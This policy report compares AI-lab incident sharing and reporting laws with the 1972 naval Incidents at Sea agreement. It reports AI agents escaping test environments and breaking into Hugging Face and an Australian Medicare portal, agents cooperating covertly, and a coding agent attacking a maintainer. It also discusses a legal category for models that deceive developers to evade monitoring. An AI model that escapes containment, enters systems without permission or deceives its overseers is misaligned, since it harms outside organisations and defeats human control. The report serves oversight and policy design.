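The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, but it did not name any. xAI is the most obvious American lab to add. Including a Chinese company became harder two months later, when three members began using the Forum to defend themselves against Chinese competitors.

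### Sharing signs of distillation

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation".

Companies routinely distill their own models, training a smaller and cheaper "student" on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* defines distillation as adversarial when someone covertly copies another company's model, often in breach of its terms of use. The copier may ask the teacher to solve thousands of hard problems and show its reasoning, then train the student on the results. The copier may also ask the teacher to correct rough reasoning, or to grade answers and explain the grades.

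Innocent customers do all of these things too, so one company often cannot tell whether it is being copied. A group of accounts that requests thousands of worked mathematics solutions might belong to a textbook publisher. If the same group sends similar requests to three labs at once, an innocent explanation is much less likely. Each lab therefore benefits when the others share what they have seen.

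The companies also had a direct financial interest. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) points out that many leading Chinese models are free or cheaper than American ones. A successful copy can therefore take customers from the company that paid to develop the original. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that month that people in the field largely accept researchers' use of the technique as long as they are not building a commercial competitor, so the objection is partly about competition.

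Sharing information about distillation is partly about safety as well. Meserole argued that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly. This is a serious concern, but it does not explain why the labs organized around distillation first. An agent that breaks into other companies' computers is at least as dangerous, and the labs have announced no comparable arrangement for warning one another about such agents.

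The best explanation is that reporting a distillation attempt does the reporter almost no harm. The company is the victim, it admits no mistake, and being copied suggests that its model is good. The culprit is also outside the group, so no member has to accuse another. A lab that reports its own runaway agent admits a mistake, makes its model look bad, and identifies a member of the group as the culprit. Governments were likewise more willing to use their hotlines to reassure a rival than to admit an accident.

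Even so, the labs did not act especially fast. OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek of copying in January 2025, about fifteen months before Bloomberg's report. FDD, a Washington research institute, blames uncertainty about antitrust law for the companies' caution. If the labs took that long to cooperate against a common opponent, they will probably take longer to tell each other about embarrassing accidents.

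The arrangement also gives Chinese developers a reason to distrust the Forum. In May, Fudan University described distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American labs were now calling theft. A Chinese company that shared its accidents through the Forum would be reporting them to the body that collects evidence against companies like it. By contrast, the only members of the naval agreement were the two navies with complaints against each other.

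### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum argued that people confuse three activities that need different rules. Information sharing is a continuing, voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments, meant to prevent future trouble. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing an emergency and recovering from it, and the affected developer's staff do most of this work.

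The distinction is useful because a rule that suits one activity can interfere with another. A company will tell its rivals less if sharing a finding with them creates a legal duty to report it to a regulator. If a deadline requires companies to explain an incident before they understand its cause, their reports will be unreliable. And a regulator that receives a prompt report may have no staff who can act on it.

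In this scheme, an Incidents-at-Sea style notice falls between incident reporting and information sharing, because a particular event triggers it but it goes to a rival instead of an authority. The Forum would leave near misses and lesser incidents to voluntary sharing, which is sensible if companies do share them, but its own agreement has no category for them. A serious accident goes to a regulator, if anyone, and competitors may hear of it only if the developer publishes it.

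Existing law does little to correct this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief, notes that OpenAI told European Union authorities about the Hugging Face attack, while California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Even the European rules do not require a developer to share what it has learned with the rest of the industry. The public learned of that summer's incidents from outside researchers, government testers, the attacked companies and the AI developers themselves.

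### The SAFE proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would be a channel for accidents. The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft proposal for it on 4 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face among the drafters. The alliance had more than 120 members by the following week.

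Their model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the airline industry. Pilots and others send it confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls, and its analysts look for patterns. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, said the software that connects an AI agent to its tools is like a flight recorder because it can observe everything the agent does.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's computers without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so. They would also report some near misses and preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its actions and the passwords or permissions it had.

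The draft adds that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so OpenAI or Anthropic would have to report an attack even if the agent believed its target was a simulation. The rule also avoids an argument about who is to blame. *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that some industry critics attribute the summer's incidents to the companies' poor security, while others worry about agents pursuing goals of their own. A company could send its report before anyone had settled that question, just as two navies could exchange reports on a collision before deciding which captain had caused it.

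The draft sets a separate deadline for each stage:

| Deadline | What the member does | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible, and within 72 hours for customers whose data may be exposed | Warns those affected | Affected organizations and customers |
| Four business days | Sends a first confidential report | SAFE |
| 30 days, where security and the law allow | Publishes a preliminary account of the facts | The public |
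| 90 days | Explains what it has fixed | Not specified in public summaries |

This schedule largely meets the Forum's objection to hasty deadlines, because a company would have to report what happened within days but would have weeks to find out why. The attack on Hugging Face lasted until 13 July. If SAFE had existed, and OpenAI had been a member and counted the deadline from that day, the exchange would have had a confidential report by 17 July.

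SAFE would act as a partial clearing house. It would collect confidential reports, look for recurring failures and publish recommendations. It might also publish tests and detection rules that other companies could use. Government agencies could take part as observers but would have no control. But companies would identify themselves when they published their own accounts, and the draft offers them no legal immunity in return.

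Its larger weakness is its membership. Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance, and *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Google does not either. A reporting system without these three companies would miss many of the most capable agents. Victims could still report some of those agents' accidents, as Hugging Face would have done, but only a developer can supply the agent's full record.

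SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invited comments on the draft. Since then, there has been no public sign that anyone has started sending reports.

### Testing a rival's models

Companies can also learn about each other's failures by looking for them. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and on 27 August both published their findings. Each gave the other special access, relaxing some of its usual external safeguards so that the tests could run.

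Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, including ones about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's own models answered more often but made more mistakes. Each company published results that were unflattering to itself as well as to its competitor.

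A test of this kind has an advantage over any system of notices, because the developer does not decide what its rival finds out. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could not provide any warning before release. They also could not have detected an accident inside either company. The two labs described the exercise as a pilot and did not commit to repeating it on a schedule.

A few weeks before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI answered that evaluating rivals' systems was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety tests, so the companies kept their commercial quarrel separate from safety work, much as the navies did in 1980.

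### OpenAI's public disclosure

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also publicly disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The voluntary investigation that followed produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, according to GovAI, but its limited scope left important questions unanswered.

Publication reaches developers that no agreement covers, including xAI and the Chinese companies, and it may encourage other companies to disclose their own incidents. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that other AI companies disclosed troubling events of their own after OpenAI's disclosure. This is some evidence against the fear that the first company to admit a failure will suffer alone while its competitors stay silent. The evidence is weaker for accidents that stay inside a company, because an attack on an outside company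 is likely to become public anyway.

Publication, however, gives other labs an incomplete warning. The company has to leave out details that would help an attacker, and another lab may need those same details. The company also chooses what to disclose and, at least at first, gives the account itself. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how further facts about the agents behind the July attack emerged only after the initial disclosure.

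### Which parts of the naval agreement are missing

| Part of the 1972 agreement | Forum agreement | SAFE draft | OpenAI-Anthropic tests, 2025 | OpenAI's public disclosure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | None known, apart from limits on using what others share | None, though it recommends security controls | None | None |
| Notice before a hazardous act | Possible for dangerous capabilities; no known duty | None; reports follow the event | None; the models were already public | None |
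| Incident reports to the other side | No category for accidents | Yes, through the exchange | Test results only | Yes, but to the public |
| Regular joint review | None announced | The exchange would review incidents | A single exercise | None |

None of these arrangements includes rules of conduct like the navies'. The labs have not agreed on what their agents may do to one another's systems, or on how far one company may go in studying another's model. Each developer writes its own terms of use and enforces them by closing accounts, as Anthropic did to OpenAI in 2025 in a dispute over what counted as acceptable behavior between competitors. The navies had many such disputes, but they had shared written standards for judging them.

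Advance notice of hazardous acts is almost as rare. No lab has publicly committed to warning the others before it runs a test in which agents might reach the internet, although a warning would have helped Hugging Face's security staff understand what they were seeing.

The missing joint review would be the easiest part to add, because the Forum's members already have a confidential setting and lawyers who have agreed on what may be said there. They could meet once a year to go through each company's worst accidents. The three largest labs are already talking. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and he gave the airline industry as a precedent (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*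 (The Information) reports that the three also hope to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could write rules of conduct, though neither xAI nor the Chinese labs would have agreed to them.

A review needs to hear from both sides of an accident, but in the best-known case the two sides belong to different groups. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the July attack, belongs to the Forum, and Hugging Face, which they attacked, belongs to the alliance behind SAFE. Unless one group invites the other's member, each would hear only one side's account.

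## Deciding which conduct, accidents and findings the agreement covers

Hugging Face could see the attack of July 2026 because it happened on its own computers. If OpenAI had caught its agents as they were leaving the test environment, only OpenAI would have known. If a test had shown only that the agents were capable of such an attack, there would have been no event to see. An agreement between rivals should cover all three situations in separate clauses, because the parties can see and check different things in each.

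In 1972, US and Soviet negotiators could fit rules for captains and an exchange of reports into one short text, but rival AI developers would have to draft three separate duties covering conduct, accidents and findings.

| Duty | Example | Who knows | What starts the clock | How a rival can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of conduct | One lab's agents enter another company's systems | Both sides, once they know whose agents they are | Nothing; the rule always applies | From its own records |
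| Accident notice | A model gets out of a test environment but reaches nobody else | The developer | The developer's discovery of the accident | Hardly at all |
| Notice of a finding | A test shows that a safeguard fails | The developer | No obvious date | Often by running the same test on its own models |

The rules of conduct can be strict, because a victim has its own evidence that someone broke them. An accident notice depends almost entirely on the developer's honesty, so the agreement should define accidents by facts that are hard to dispute. Findings can reveal the most about how a company builds its models, but a rival can confirm many of them independently.

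### Rules of conduct for AI agents

The 1972 rules on keeping clear, mock attacks and signals bound captains, who could follow them. An AI agent can't be a party to an agreement, and an agent that has escaped is no longer doing what its developer wants. Rules for agents therefore have to bind developers, covering what they build around an agent and when they switch it off. The naval rules translate fairly well into rules of this kind.

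An agent would keep clear by staying out of any system whose owner has not given it permission to enter. Permission is usually easier to judge than distance at sea, since the agent either had it or did not. Website owners already use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to avoid certain pages, although visitors can ignore it.

The hard cases involve access that is open to customers but disputed between competitors, as when Anthropic closed OpenAI's account in 2025. If the agreement banned everything that a rival's terms of use forbid, each company could change the agreement by changing its own terms. It would be better to leave distillation and similar disputes to contracts and the courts. The navies made a comparable choice about surveillance.

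Hugging Face was in much the same position as a ship's captain who cannot tell that an attack is simulated. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. According to Arnold and Llerena, it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and was relying on an isolated environment to contain the agents. When the agents escaped, their intrusion into Hugging Face was real, regardless of what OpenAI had intended.

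A rule for labs could forbid offensive tests against anyone's live systems without the owner's consent. It could also require a warning a few days before any test that would be dangerous if the agents escaped, as the navies warned of missile exercises. Labs test their models constantly, so if every test required a warning, other labs would soon ignore them. Limiting the duty to hacking tests with the safety filters off would produce fewer, more useful warnings.

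Agreed signals would have to identify an agent's developer, tell the agent to leave, and reach a person. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public learned only on 21 July that the agents were OpenAI's. A digitally signed label on an agent's traffic, naming its developer, could prevent such a delay in some cases. The developer's network equipment should attach the label, because a misbehaving agent might remove or forge one that it controlled. Traffic from an agent that finds its own way onto the internet may still be unlabeled, so labels would help most with agents that go wrong during ordinary, authorized work.

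A stop signal would let the owner of a system order an agent to leave. A company could abuse it to drive away a competitor's legitimate agents, but the damage would be small if the signal only made an agent leave the sender's own system, which the sender is generally free to close to visitors anyway. The developer's monitoring software, not the model, should act on the signal, for the same reason that the model should not control its own label.

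The most useful signal is probably a telephone number. A victim needs to be able to reach, at any hour, someone who can switch the agents off, and a call works even if the agents ignore all instructions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* already requires each large developer to name a first, second and third contact, though only for inquiries from government. An agreement could give the same list to other labs and to anyone whose systems an agent has entered, and require that one of the three always answers.

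These rules should protect outsiders as well as the parties. The year's two best-known victims were Hugging Face, a platform, and the Australian government's Medicare portal, which an OpenAI agent breached in June. Neither victim was a frontier developer, so a promise that covered only the signatories' own systems would not have protected them. The navies closed a similar gap with their 1973 protocol on non-military ships.

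### Accidents that only the developer sees

On 20 July, the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described a separate accident. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An accident clause is mainly for events like this one, because someone who came across the post would have had little reason to connect it with an escaped model.

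An accident clause has to specify when the deadline for giving notice starts. If it starts on discovery, a company can spend weeks investigating before it admits to having "discovered" anything. Starting it when the company has good reason to believe an accident has happened leaves less room for delay, but some early notices will turn out to be wrong. The agreement should therefore let a party correct or withdraw a notice without embarrassment.

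The clause should also specify who is warned first. Rival labs can use a warning about an escaped agent, but the organization whose computers the agent has entered needs it more urgently and may not be a party to the agreement.

Near misses need a lighter duty. They don't require a same-night alert, but other labs may have the same weak point, so a developer could keep the records and bring the case to a regular meeting. This works only if the records exist, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost before the company knows it needs them.

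### Findings without an event

A finding rarely has a clear date. A test gives a worrying result, someone repeats the test with different settings, and a few weeks later the team agrees that the model can do what the first test suggested. A 72-hour deadline makes little sense if nobody can say when it began.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens such a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. A test result that contradicted the claim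 would presumably count even if nobody had misused the model.

This definition is useful because each developer says in advance what would count as bad news. But a developer that claims little would have few contradictory findings to report, so the agreement would have to set a minimum set of claims. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting laws can create a similar incentive, because a company may assess its risks less rigorously if only a risk assessment can trigger a report. Ortega's proposal also covers only models already released to the public, although he notes that developers could write such cases earlier to cover internal use. Twenty-four hours is probably too short a deadline for a finding, because a single test result may be a fluke.

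State law already comes closer to a workable duty. California, New York and Illinois all provide for large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months, whether or not an accident has happened. Rival labs could exchange routine findings on the same schedule.

Urgent findings would need their own trigger. It could be a developer's decision to delay a release, restrict a model or add a safeguard because of a test result. Companies record such decisions, so the date is hard to dispute. This trigger would miss a developer that learned of a danger and did nothing, so a second, independent test with the same result should also count.

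### What existing laws count as an incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which first appeared in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025). It has four categories:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
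- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would therefore not count as a critical safety incident if nobody had yet been hurt.

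The three states differ more on timing. Illinois' governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). New York's law takes effect the same day (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Only California's law was in force during the summer's breaches.

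The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code sets four reporting deadlines, depending on the kind of harm, and applies throughout a model's life, including development before release.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Clock starts when |
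|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that risk |
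| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU code, a death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code, serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |

Under the European code, a developer must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The American laws require much less. The first report under those laws gives the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and a developer may amend it later.

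The European category for cybersecurity breaches looks like the best fit for escaped agents, but it may not cover every breach. Under the code, the AI Act's definitions prevail over the code's own, and the Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm that results. A company's lawyers could argue that a breach without such harm is not a serious incident and that the five-day deadline never began. The code also defines a near miss, but calls for data on near misses only as background to a report on a serious incident.

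### Testing the definitions on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to find out whether definitions like these catch the events they are for. They drew on rules from public health, finance, aviation and other fields to write eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
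2. No existing rule puts it out of scope, as some do for military uses.
3. It belongs to a short list that requires escalation at once, before anyone confirms harm: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the loss of model weights, or the developer's loss of control.
4. It shares a root cause with other recent incidents, in which case officials assess them together.
5. It caused a recognized kind of harm that reaches one of the top two levels on a five-level scale.
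6. Containing it requires countries to coordinate.
7. It did permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems may share.

An official applies the criteria in order, then decides whether to escalate the incident, send an alert about it, or discard it. The third criterion is modeled on the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

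Five of the ten incidents were classified as "escalate". They included a spying campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude, and a wave of sexualized fake images from xAI's Grok that peaked at about 6,700 an hour. Two produced alerts: an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The other three were discarded under the criteria: an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets; and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

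One limit of the test is that the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. The fake images and a case about psychological harm to chatbot users did not reach the fourth level of the written scale in any single category of harm. The team rated them "escalate" only after grouping many small harms together, so those results depended partly on the team's judgment. The ten incidents also included none of the trivial malfunctions that would take up most of a duty officer's time, so the test is better evidence about missed incidents than about false alarms.

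Its criticism of existing law is more convincing. In a shorter account of the work, Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, describe three design patterns that lead regulators to miss incidents:

- Waiting for confirmed harm. A developer can see that thieves have taken its weights, but usually cannot see what they do with them. (The longer paper says that under SB 53 property damage would also make such a theft reportable, but the statute mentions only death or bodily injury.)
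- Judging each incident alone. One fake image looks minor, while millions of them do not. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, by contrast, require them to add up related computer failures that share a cause.
- Setting thresholds that nobody can test in time. An engineer cannot quickly decide whether a model has infringed an obligation under EU law that protects fundamental rights. California's numbers are easy to test, but they would miss a breach that hurt 10,000 people moderately.

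The longer paper adds a fourth pattern, treating a lasting condition as an event. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This condition has no clear starting point, so a rule triggered by an incident never applies. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies instead measure a normal level and report unusual changes. In an agreement between rivals, these reports belong at the yearly review, as patterns of harassment did for the navies.

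The second criterion needs more caution than it gets. If the US-China channel excluded military uses, it would not cover the chatbot error that nearly sent American troops onto a Chinese cargo ship.

### Two breaches and the laws that might have covered them

Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty under the state definition to report the Hugging Face breach. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but this may not have been deception. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on an outside company. The last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. California's officials also decided that the breach fell below their threshold.

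The same article identifies the underlying mistake, which is that these laws require a report only after someone has determined whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous, even though regulators need the report to find that out.

The reporting deadlines also matter. The attack ended on 13 July. If OpenAI had understood by then what its agents had done, and the breach had been reportable under every rule, the deadline would have been 16 July in New York, 18 July under the European code and 28 July in California. California's deadline would have come a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly.

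Even a timely report would have contained little information. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described people in the industry pressing for basic facts, which OpenAI promised to release without giving a date. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had then published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI contributed, while OpenAI's own update had seven bullet points. The fullest early account therefore came from the victim, which is a good reason to write rules of conduct as well as accident notices, since both sides of an encounter have records to exchange.

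In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Because its effects were minor, the breach falls below the harm categories in the American laws, and the bare facts do not suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI. The breach might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, but that is doubtful because the effects were minor and outside Europe.

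None of these rules would have required anyone to notify Australia anyway. Reports go to a state agency in America or to authorities in the European Union, which can decide whether to pass them on. An agreement between American labs, or between Washington and Beijing, would have the same defect unless it required the developer to tell the victim.

The three-month gap also shows a limit of every deadline in these laws, since each depends on what the developer knows. If OpenAI learned of the breach in June, any of the deadlines would have required notice well before September. If it learned only in September, a 72-hour rule would have made almost no difference, and the failure was in monitoring.

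| Definition | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Medicare portal, June 2026 | What the threshold costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Arguably missed | Probably missed | Too high: officials hear about harm that everyone already knows about |
| EU AI Act, definition alone | Probably missed, without serious harm | Probably missed | Too high for thefts and escapes, and partly too vague to test |
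| EU Code of Practice | Caught within five days, if it counts as a serious incident | Doubtful | About right for breaches, but "serious" invites argument |
| Gomez and colleagues | Caught at once, as loss of control | Probably caught, at least as an alert | Could be too low if "loss of control" includes every disobedient agent |
| Ortega | Missed, because the test used systems not yet public | Caught only if the model was public and the breach contradicted its safety claims | Too low if every weakened claim requires a notice within a day |

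### Where to set the threshold

If the threshold for sending a notice is too high, the agreement can appear successful while doing nothing, because the parties could comply for years without sending one. A threshold that is too low would undermine the agreement more slowly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience recorded about ten loss-of-control cases a day in July. At that rate, the people reading the notices would stop paying attention and could miss an important one. Each unnecessary notice would also give a competitor a little information, so company lawyers would soon look for reasons to send none.

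The way out is to use more than one threshold. A short list of events could require a notice whether or not anyone has been hurt:

- an agent enters an outside system without permission;
- model weights leave the developer's control;
- a model escapes its test environment and reaches the internet;
- a model in real use gives someone substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction.

A developer can usually observe all of these for itself, although the last requires some judgment about what help is "substantial". The list leaves out intent. Gomez and colleagues dropped it from their criteria because officials can seldom establish it in the first hours, and it is not a criterion in the SAFE draft either. Less serious events, including near misses and disobedient agents that never escaped, could wait for the quarterly exchange or the yearly review.

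For events on the list, the developer should warn the victim as soon as it knows whom its agent has reached. It could follow New York's standard and notify the other parties within 72 hours of reasonably believing that such an event has occurred. This notice need only be a few lines. Some engineers will object that they need those hours to contain the accident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a sensible compromise, in which the developer sends a bare notice first and the full report once the emergency is over.

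Under these terms, OpenAI would have told Hugging Face and the Australian government as soon as it traced the attack to its own agents. The lab whose model posted to GitHub would have sent the other labs a short notice. It is harder to predict how many minor cases would also qualify, since an agent that follows a wrong link into a badly protected database has entered a system without permission. The parties should therefore count the notices in the first year and revise the list at the first review.

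## Writing a notice that warns rivals without giving away secrets

A warning about a broken safeguard usually gives away little. A warning that a model has become dangerously good at something is harder to write, because competitors often most want to know that a model can do it.

### What a recipient needs in order to act

Suppose a lab discovers that its customer-service agents will hand over other people's data when the request arrives inside an attached file. A rival that wants to protect its own agents needs to know what kind of failure this is, which class of system it affects, how severe it is, how to check for it and what to do until there is a proper fix. It doesn't need to know how many chips trained the sender's model, what text the model learned from or when the next version goes on sale. (Competition law has its own objections to sharing some of these facts.)

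*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early design for dividing up such facts, called differential disclosure. Governments would receive nearly everything, including a model's architecture, training data and computing power, and details of upcoming training runs. Rival developers and outside experts would receive only facts about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards. Some of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the design probably reflects what at least one developer thought it could accept.

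The line is hard to draw, as the paper acknowledges, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions is both a safety measure and a reason to buy the model. In the paper's biosecurity example, only governments would see the list of biology papers in the training data, but rivals would learn which hazardous papers the developer had decided to include or leave out, because that counts as a safeguard. A competitor could infer a good deal about the data from those decisions. It would be safer to tell rivals what a safeguard does and how well it works, and to explain how to build it only when they could not protect themselves otherwise.

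*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an American clearing house, is stricter. It would keep architecture, datasets and training techniques out of reports, even those sent to the government, partly because thieves would want them. It would still ask for details of computing power for the government's use. The stricter rule is better for warnings, because an official can pass one on without knowing a model's architecture, and each extra copy of such information increases the risk of theft.

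| Fact | Does a rival need it? | Who else might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of failure and severity | Yes, to decide how fast to act | Government, affected customers |
| Class of system affected | Yes, to know whether it has the problem | Same |
| How to check, and an interim fix | Yes | Companies that build on the model |
| Name and version of the sender's model | No | The clearing house, the sender's customers |
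| Architecture, training data and methods | No | Government, according to Kolt and colleagues; nobody, according to the 2024 clearing-house proposal |
| Computing power | No | Government, according to both |
| Release plans | No | Government, if it tests models before release |

Recipients will ask for more detail. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while recipients wanted long ones, and existing forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product, to repair a flaw. A rival checking its own model for a similar flaw has little use for those details, and they would help it identify the sender.

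Every notice should include whether the flaw is already public. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities, but only two of the 12 forms include a question about it.

### When the warning reveals a capability

A lab might find that its unreleased model can break into the control systems of power stations. If the lab sends rivals a signed notice that omits every technical detail, they still learn that such a model probably exists and who has it. They may improve their defenses, spend more money to catch up, or do both.

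In an example with invented numbers, a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain lab has the capability. A lab that has it would send a notice 80 percent of the time, and a lab that doesn't would send one 10 percent of the time because it misread a test. Receiving a notice would then raise the rival's estimate from 30 percent to about 77 percent.

Imagine 1,000 labs like this one. The capability exists at 300 of them, and 240 of those send a notice. Of the other 700, 70 send one by mistake. A signed notice therefore comes from a lab with the capability in 240 cases out of 310:

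(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%

Now suppose that four such labs report to a clearing house, which passes on a single notice without saying who sent it. Each lab has a one-in-four chance of being the sender. The rival also has to consider that the other three kept quiet. In the imagined thousand, 690 labs stay silent and 60 of those have the capability, or about 9 percent. The estimate for any one lab is then:

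(1/4 × 77%) + (3/4 × 9%) ≈ 26%

This is slightly lower than the rival's original estimate, because the three silences together lower the estimate more than the one notice raises it. The rival has still received a warning, since the chance that at least one of the four labs has the capability rises from 76 to 83 percent.

The result assumes that the rival is not one of the four labs, sees each of them as equally likely to have the capability, and knows how often labs send notices. It also assumes that one lab having the capability does not make another more likely to have it, that all four have had time to send a notice, and that nothing in the notice points to the sender.

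| What the rival sees | Its estimate for one particular lab |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| A signed notice from that lab | 77% |
| No notice from that lab, which had time to send one | 9% |
| One unsigned notice from four labs | 26% |
| The same, but the rival is one of the four and knows it sent nothing | 32% |
| One unsigned notice from four labs, when the rival is 90% sure that this lab wrote it | 71% |

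The last row is the most worrying because removing a name achieves little if the rest of the notice identifies the sender. Kolt and colleagues warn that readers may recognize a developer from the tests it ran. Leaving a notice unsigned also does little to hide a lab that everyone knows is ahead.

The more reliably labs report, the more a rival learns from a lab's silence. In the same calculation, if labs with the capability sent notices 95 percent of the time, silence would lower a rival's estimate of the chance that a lab has the capability to about 2 percent. This is another reason to hide which lab sent each notice.

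Still, a capability seldom stays secret for long. Competitors learned more from Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, than they would have from an unsigned notice. Elmgren and Koh think the release also pushed the Trump administration to take frontier risks more seriously. A lab that plans to announce a model within weeks loses only those weeks of secrecy by warning others first.

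Sometimes other companies need the warning and rival labs don't. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find that a biology tool can design proteins that work like those of dangerous pathogens but don't resemble them. Companies that make DNA to order usually screen orders for resemblance to known pathogens, so they would miss these designs. They need to know about this gap, but they can start closing it without knowing whose tool exposed it. In this scenario, many others could build a similar tool within six to twelve months, so an early warning would give the companies several months to prepare.

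### How a clearing house would work

A notice would pass through a clearing house in five steps:

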